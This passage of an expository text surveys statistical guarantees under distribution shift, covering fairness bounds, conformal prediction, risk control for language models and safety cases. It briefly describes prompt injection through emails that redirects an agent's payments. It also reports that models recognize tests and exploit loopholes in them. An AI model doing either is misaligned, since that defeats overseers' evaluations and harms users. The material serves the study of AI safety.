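In one study, the groups are parts, or fields, of the instructions that a language-model agent gives to other software, such as the amount and the account in an instruction to pay an invoice. An attacker can hide text in an email to make the agent change the account. Fields that set the target of an action, like the account, made up about 12% of all fields in the study's data, so a 1% limit on manipulated fields overall would allow about 8% of target fields to be manipulated. In one test, a safeguard with an overall limit of 10% let through manipulated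 values in only 2.9% of fields, but these included every target field that the attacker had changed.

Population change makes this worse. If a group's share $p$ of the population stays fixed, its rate can change by up to $\varepsilon/p$, because the entire population change may occur within that group. The table uses a distance of $\varepsilon = 0.05$.

| Group's share of the population | Largest change in the group's rate |
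|---|---|
| 50% | 10 points |
| 20% | 25 points |
| 10% | 50 points |
| 5% | 100 points |

In the last row, changing 5% of the population can replace the whole group, so the group's rate could take any value. The smallest group also determines how far a fairness gap can grow, because in the worst case the entire change falls within that group.

A true positive rate depends on an even smaller group, because it is calculated only from patients who are ill. In the first section's table, 200 of the 2,000 patients (10%) are ill patients in group B. A distance of 0.01 allows 20 of those 200 to be replaced. If the model caught all 20 but misses their replacements, group B's TPR falls from 80% to 70%, although 99% of the hospital's patients are the same as before.

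A developer can avoid dividing by $p$ by certifying each group separately and limiting the change within each group, as *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* does with its group budgets. This requires enough test data from every group. With Rahman and colleagues' method, $n$ examples can't certify a limit below $1/(n+1)$, so a 1% limit needs at least 99 examples. They had between 0 and 22 examples of fields for passwords and other credentials, so they had to pool them with other high-risk fields.

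### Two futures that look the same

All these bounds need a limit on the distance, and data gathered before deployment can't always supply one. In the earlier pneumonia example, the same rise in coughing had two explanations. Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* that the ambiguity can remain even under covariate shift, where people with the same features have the same risk in both populations.

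They consider any method that sees labelled data from the old population and unlabelled data from the new one. Their construction can be retold with thermometers. Suppose a hospital's old thermometers recorded only odd tenths of a degree (37.1, 37.3 and so on), its new ones record only even tenths, and every patient in the old records was healthy. Consider two possible futures:

- Every new patient is healthy.
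- Every new patient is ill.

Both futures fit all the old records and all the new temperatures. Both also satisfy covariate shift, which requires a given temperature to carry the same risk in both populations, because the populations have no temperatures in common. A model that flags 30% of the new patients is wrong about 30% of them in the first future, where none should be flagged, and 70% in the second, where all should be. Whatever share the model flags, its two error rates add up to 100%, so no certificate of an error rate below 50% can be true in both futures. More old records or new temperatures wouldn't change this.

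A doctor would reasonably expect patients at 37.2 degrees to be like those at 37.1 and 37.3, but this is an additional assumption, based on knowledge of bodies and thermometers. The two sets of readings have almost the same share of patients in each temperature range, but their total variation distance is the maximum possible because they have no reading in common.

The argument applies to fairness too. Suppose the model flags half of group B's new patients. Group B's true positive rate (TPR) is 100% if exactly the flagged patients are ill, and 0% if exactly the unflagged patients are ill, though the base rate is 50% in both cases. If group A's TPR is 80%, the gap between the groups is either 20 or 80 points. Demographic parity doesn't have this problem because it doesn't depend on outcomes.

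Reweighting old data to resemble new data doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Ben-David and colleagues describe two cases that look alike in advance. Reweighting reduces the error rate from 100% to almost zero in one case and raises it from zero to almost 100% in the other.

Earlier work showed that learning can succeed if the two populations have similar features and some single model of the chosen type is accurate on both. But the second condition depends on outcomes in the new population, so unlabelled records can't confirm it. Ben-David and Urner found in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that, even under very strong assumptions, the amount of data required can grow without limit as the number of possible feature combinations grows. They also found settings in which most of that data can be unlabelled, which is usually much cheaper.

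These results imply that a certificate for the new population always relies on an assumption that doesn't come from the data. They describe the worst case, so they don't imply that models usually fail in new places. Many of the measurements in earlier sections show that fairness sometimes transfers well.

Some models satisfy fairness constraints however much deployment data differ from training data. A model that flags nobody has a selection rate, TPR and FPR of zero in every group, so it satisfies demographic parity and equalized odds in every population. So does a model that flags everyone, or one that flags people by tossing a coin. Similarly, a chatbot that refuses every request never gives dangerous advice. These guarantees are unconditional because the system's behaviour doesn't depend on anything that could change, but this also makes the system useless. A guarantee about harm therefore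 needs to include a statement of how useful the system is.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a popular way to attach a guarantee to any predictive model, even one whose internals nobody understands. Suppose a model predicts how many days patients will stay in hospital, and the hospital wants a range that contains the true figure 90% of the time. The hospital takes 99 past patients whose data weren't used to train the model, measures the model's error for each, and finds the 90th smallest error. If that error is three days, the range for a new patient is the prediction plus or minus three days.

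The method works because a new patient's error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This requires the patients to be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the 100 is equally probable. If the new patient comes from a different population, the ranking argument fails.

The range then misses more often, but the basic inequality still applies. At a distance of 0.10, 90% coverage can fall to 80%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) improves on this by comparing only the model's errors in the two populations. The distance between errors can't be larger than the distance between full records, and is often much smaller, for example when the change affects features that the model ignores.

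One method gives recent records more weight, since they are likely to resemble the next case. On Australian electricity-use data, the ordinary method's coverage fell far below 90% over a long stretch, while the weighted method's coverage stayed close to 90%. The weights must be fixed in advance, and the guarantee weakens if recent data don't resemble the next case.

A developer still doesn't know the distance between the training and deployment populations, which *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* calls impractical to estimate without the formulas for their distributions. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, also object that a total variation bound can't show how the loss of coverage varies with the coverage requested. They use Wasserstein distance instead, which lets them separate the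 effects of covariate shift and concept shift.

### Risk control for language models

Conformal prediction limits how often a predicted range misses the true value, and conformal risk control extends this to other harms. Researchers often use it to decide when a language model should answer. Each answer gets a confidence score, and the model gives the answer only if the score is above a cutoff. The developer sets the cutoff on held-out questions so that the error rate stays below a limit.

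Some versions of the guarantee are weaker than they appear. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) points out that its bound is an average over possible sets of held-out questions. If half of those sets led to an error rate of 2% and half to 8%, the average would meet a 5% limit, but half of all developers would have a system that exceeded it. Other versions give a high-confidence guarantee, like the Seldonian one, which caps the share of developers whose systems can exceed the limit.

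Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, tested the high-confidence kind of guarantee on six open models. When the held-out and test questions came from the same dataset, the simplest method certified 51 combinations of model, task and settings, and none exceeded its limit in testing. Kotte then set cutoffs on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the cutoff after each answer did no better.

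The new datasets were simply much harder. The models got 40% to 84% of all questions wrong, and that forces any method to stay silent often. Out of 100 questions with a 40% error rate, a model can give at most 60 correct answers, and a 10% limit allows only 6.7 wrong answers beside them. It must decline at least a third of the questions. For an overall error rate $\mu$ and a limit $\alpha$, the minimum is

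$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}.$$

At an error rate of 84%, it is 82%. The cutoffs from the old dataset usually let the models answer too often. The 16 cases come from only three pairs of datasets, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent cases would be. They also all involve an abrupt change. When Kotte simulated gradual drift, fixed cutoffs failed in 15 of 25 settings and adjustable ones failed in only one.

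Kotte also tried a monitor that lets the model answer only while the evidence indicates that it is within the limit. With this monitor, the model never exceeded the limit in the 16 cases, whatever the shift. However, the monitor needs the correct answer to every question, including those the model declined. Kotte proves that if correct answers are available only for questions the model answered, any method that ever answers can exceed the limit under some shift. This is the selective labels problem again, with declined questions in place of rejected applicants.

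Changing the order of questions can make a guarantee fail. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged test questions, sometimes putting easy ones before hard ones. On two arrangements of school mathematics problems, conformal risk control exceeded a 5% limit in all ten runs, with error rates of 5.4% and 14.6%. The paper's method, which keeps checking as outcomes arrive, stayed within its limit in all 16 settings.

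In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) changed the mix of question types, much as a demographic shift changes the mix of people. A single cutoff broke the 10% limit in up to 47% of trials. They then set separate cutoffs for subjects and difficulty levels so that a change in the mix would matter less. On one benchmark, two of the three models had no violations in 500 trials, but the share of questions they answered fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of the two declined every question, while the other still exceeded the limit for some groups.

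The choice of rate matters here as it does for fairness. For each kind of field, Rahman and colleagues distinguish the rate of successful attacks among all fields from the rate among attacked fields. In their tests, attackers targeted 85% to 94% of target fields. If 5% of attacks succeed, the overall rate for target fields is 4.5% when 90% of them are attacked and 0.05% when 1% are. An overall rate certified in a quiet period could therefore rise ninetyfold without any change in the safeguard. The rate among attacked fields would stay at 5% if the attacks themselves stayed the same, just as a TPR can stay the same when the base rate shifts. But attackers have an incentive to change their attacks, and they can keep looking for inputs on which the safeguard fails. A limit on distance based on how much ordinary users vary doesn't account for such changes.

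### Tests before release

Most safety claims about AI systems come with no formal guarantee. A developer tests the system before release and reports the results. These claims still rely on the assumption that results on the test questions will hold for the questions users ask, and that assumption is harder to examine when nobody has written it down.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) finds that a language model's measured safety can differ by about 5 to 20 percentage points between response formats, such as multiple choice and open-ended answers. The paper also warns that testing a model on its own gives an inaccurate measure of its safety when people will use it inside an agent, where added software lets it carry out tasks.

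Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed.

The basic inequality guarantees less when a model can recognize tests. Suppose a model receives an equal mix of tests and real requests and correctly identifies 90% of them. The total variation distance between tests and real requests is then at least $2\times0.9-1=0.8$, so a harm rate of 1% in testing would be compatible with 81% in use. The model may still behave identically in both, and a large distance is no evidence that it doesn't. But the developer can no longer infer good behaviour in use from similarity to the tests, and needs some other reason to expect it, which more test questions of the same kind won't provide.

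The same calculation works for an ordinary classifier trained to tell old records from new ones. If the classifier succeeds, this proves that the populations differ by at least a certain amount. If it fails, the populations may be similar, or the classifier may have missed the difference.

Developers can also respond to an inconclusive test by acting as if the danger were real. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing couldn't rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

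### Is a conditional guarantee worth having?

People can reasonably disagree about whether to seek a guarantee about deployment if every such guarantee depends on a premise. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* argues that conditional bounds let developers recognize unsuitable uses in advance. If a plausible shift could push the fairness gap beyond the limit, the developer can decide not to deploy the model. Kotte similarly argues for calculating the minimum share of questions a model must decline, since this can show that a target is out of reach before anyone spends time on it.

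Stating the premise also lets other people check it. A doctor who reads that a certificate assumes unchanged symptoms among ill patients may know that a screening programme is about to start, which could make that assumption false. A bare claim that "the model is fair" would give the doctor no specific assumption to check.

The opposing worry is that a certificate makes people overconfident. The 95% accounts only for sampling error, but a manager may read it as the chance that the system is safe. If there is a 30% chance that the premise is false, the chance that the limit holds in deployment could be as low as 65%. Usually nobody estimates the chance that the premise is false, so people leave it out of the discussion. Even without a formal guarantee, good test results persuaded Amsterdam's project manager to go ahead with the live pilot.

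This concern is mainly about how people report and read guarantees. Refusing to compute one would leave the premise in place and sampling error uncontrolled. Rahman and colleagues sensibly use the word "certificate" only when test and deployment data are exchangeable or after recalibration on new data. For results under other shifts, they report how often the limit held. Kotte says explicitly that the guarantees are "voided by shift". A sales brochure can easily omit such caveats when it cites a paper's result, so the concern has some merit even if the mathematics is correct.

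*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing guarantees on much more than a sample of past cases. The approach combines three parts: a mathematical model of how the AI system affects the world, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification within that model. For the hospital, the model might describe how epidemics spread, how patients reach the hospital and what nurses do after a flag. The proof could then cover changes that the hospital can describe but has never seen, including those its own decisions cause.

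The model of the world can be wrong. If it leaves out screening programmes, the TPR falls even though the proof is valid. The argument of Ben-David and colleagues also applies, since two models can fit every observation so far and still make different predictions about the next population. A developer can allow for many possible worlds, but allowing for too many makes the bounds as uninformative as those of the worst-case methods. The approach looks strongest where the science is well established, as with the physics of a machine, and weaker where the outcome depends on how doctors, borrowers or attackers will behave. Even then, people can test a detailed model's predictions one by one, which they can't do with a single number for total distance.

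A fourth position is that a guarantee should be one part of a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, like those nuclear plant operators already prepare. Each premise needs its own support. The certificate covers sampling error, medical knowledge supports the claim that symptoms are stable, and monitoring is meant to detect when that claim stops being true. This approach suits frequent, recoverable harms because the hospital can notice a rise in false alarms and correct it. With rare or irreversible harms, the first sign of a false premise may be the accident that the safety case was meant to prevent, so the argument has to rely more on limiting what the system can do.

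The safety-case position seems the most defensible of the four for a system like the hospital's, partly because it can incorporate the others. It uses conditional guarantees, can include an explicit model of the world, and requires someone to justify the premise that a certificate leaves unproven.

### The form of an accurate guarantee

An accurate guarantee includes six pieces of information. The earlier Seldonian test with 2,000 healthy patients from group B gave an upper bound of 19.7% on the FPR. The hospital could turn this into a statement about deployment as follows.

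| Part | The hospital's guarantee |
|---|---|
| Model | The tested version, with its cutoffs |
| Measure | At most 25% of healthy patients flagged |
| Population | Group B patients at this hospital, as in the 2019 records |
| Permitted shift | Healthy patients in group B differ from those of 2019 by a total variation distance of at most 0.05 |
| Confidence | 95%, over the random draw of the test records |
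| Expiry | Two years, or earlier if a listed event occurs |

The limit is 25% because the permitted shift adds 5 points to the 19.7%. With the original limit of 20%, the certificate would hold only up to a distance of 0.003, or a change of three patients in every thousand.

The expiry date follows from the permitted shift and an estimate of how fast the patient population changes. If earlier records suggest a distance of at most 0.02 between one year's healthy patients and the next, the distance is at most 0.04 after two years and could reach 0.06 after three. That estimate comes from ordinary years, so the hospital should also list events that end the guarantee at once, such as an epidemic, a new scanner, a screening programme or a change in who the hospital treats. Updating the model also ends the guarantee, because the tests were done on the old version.
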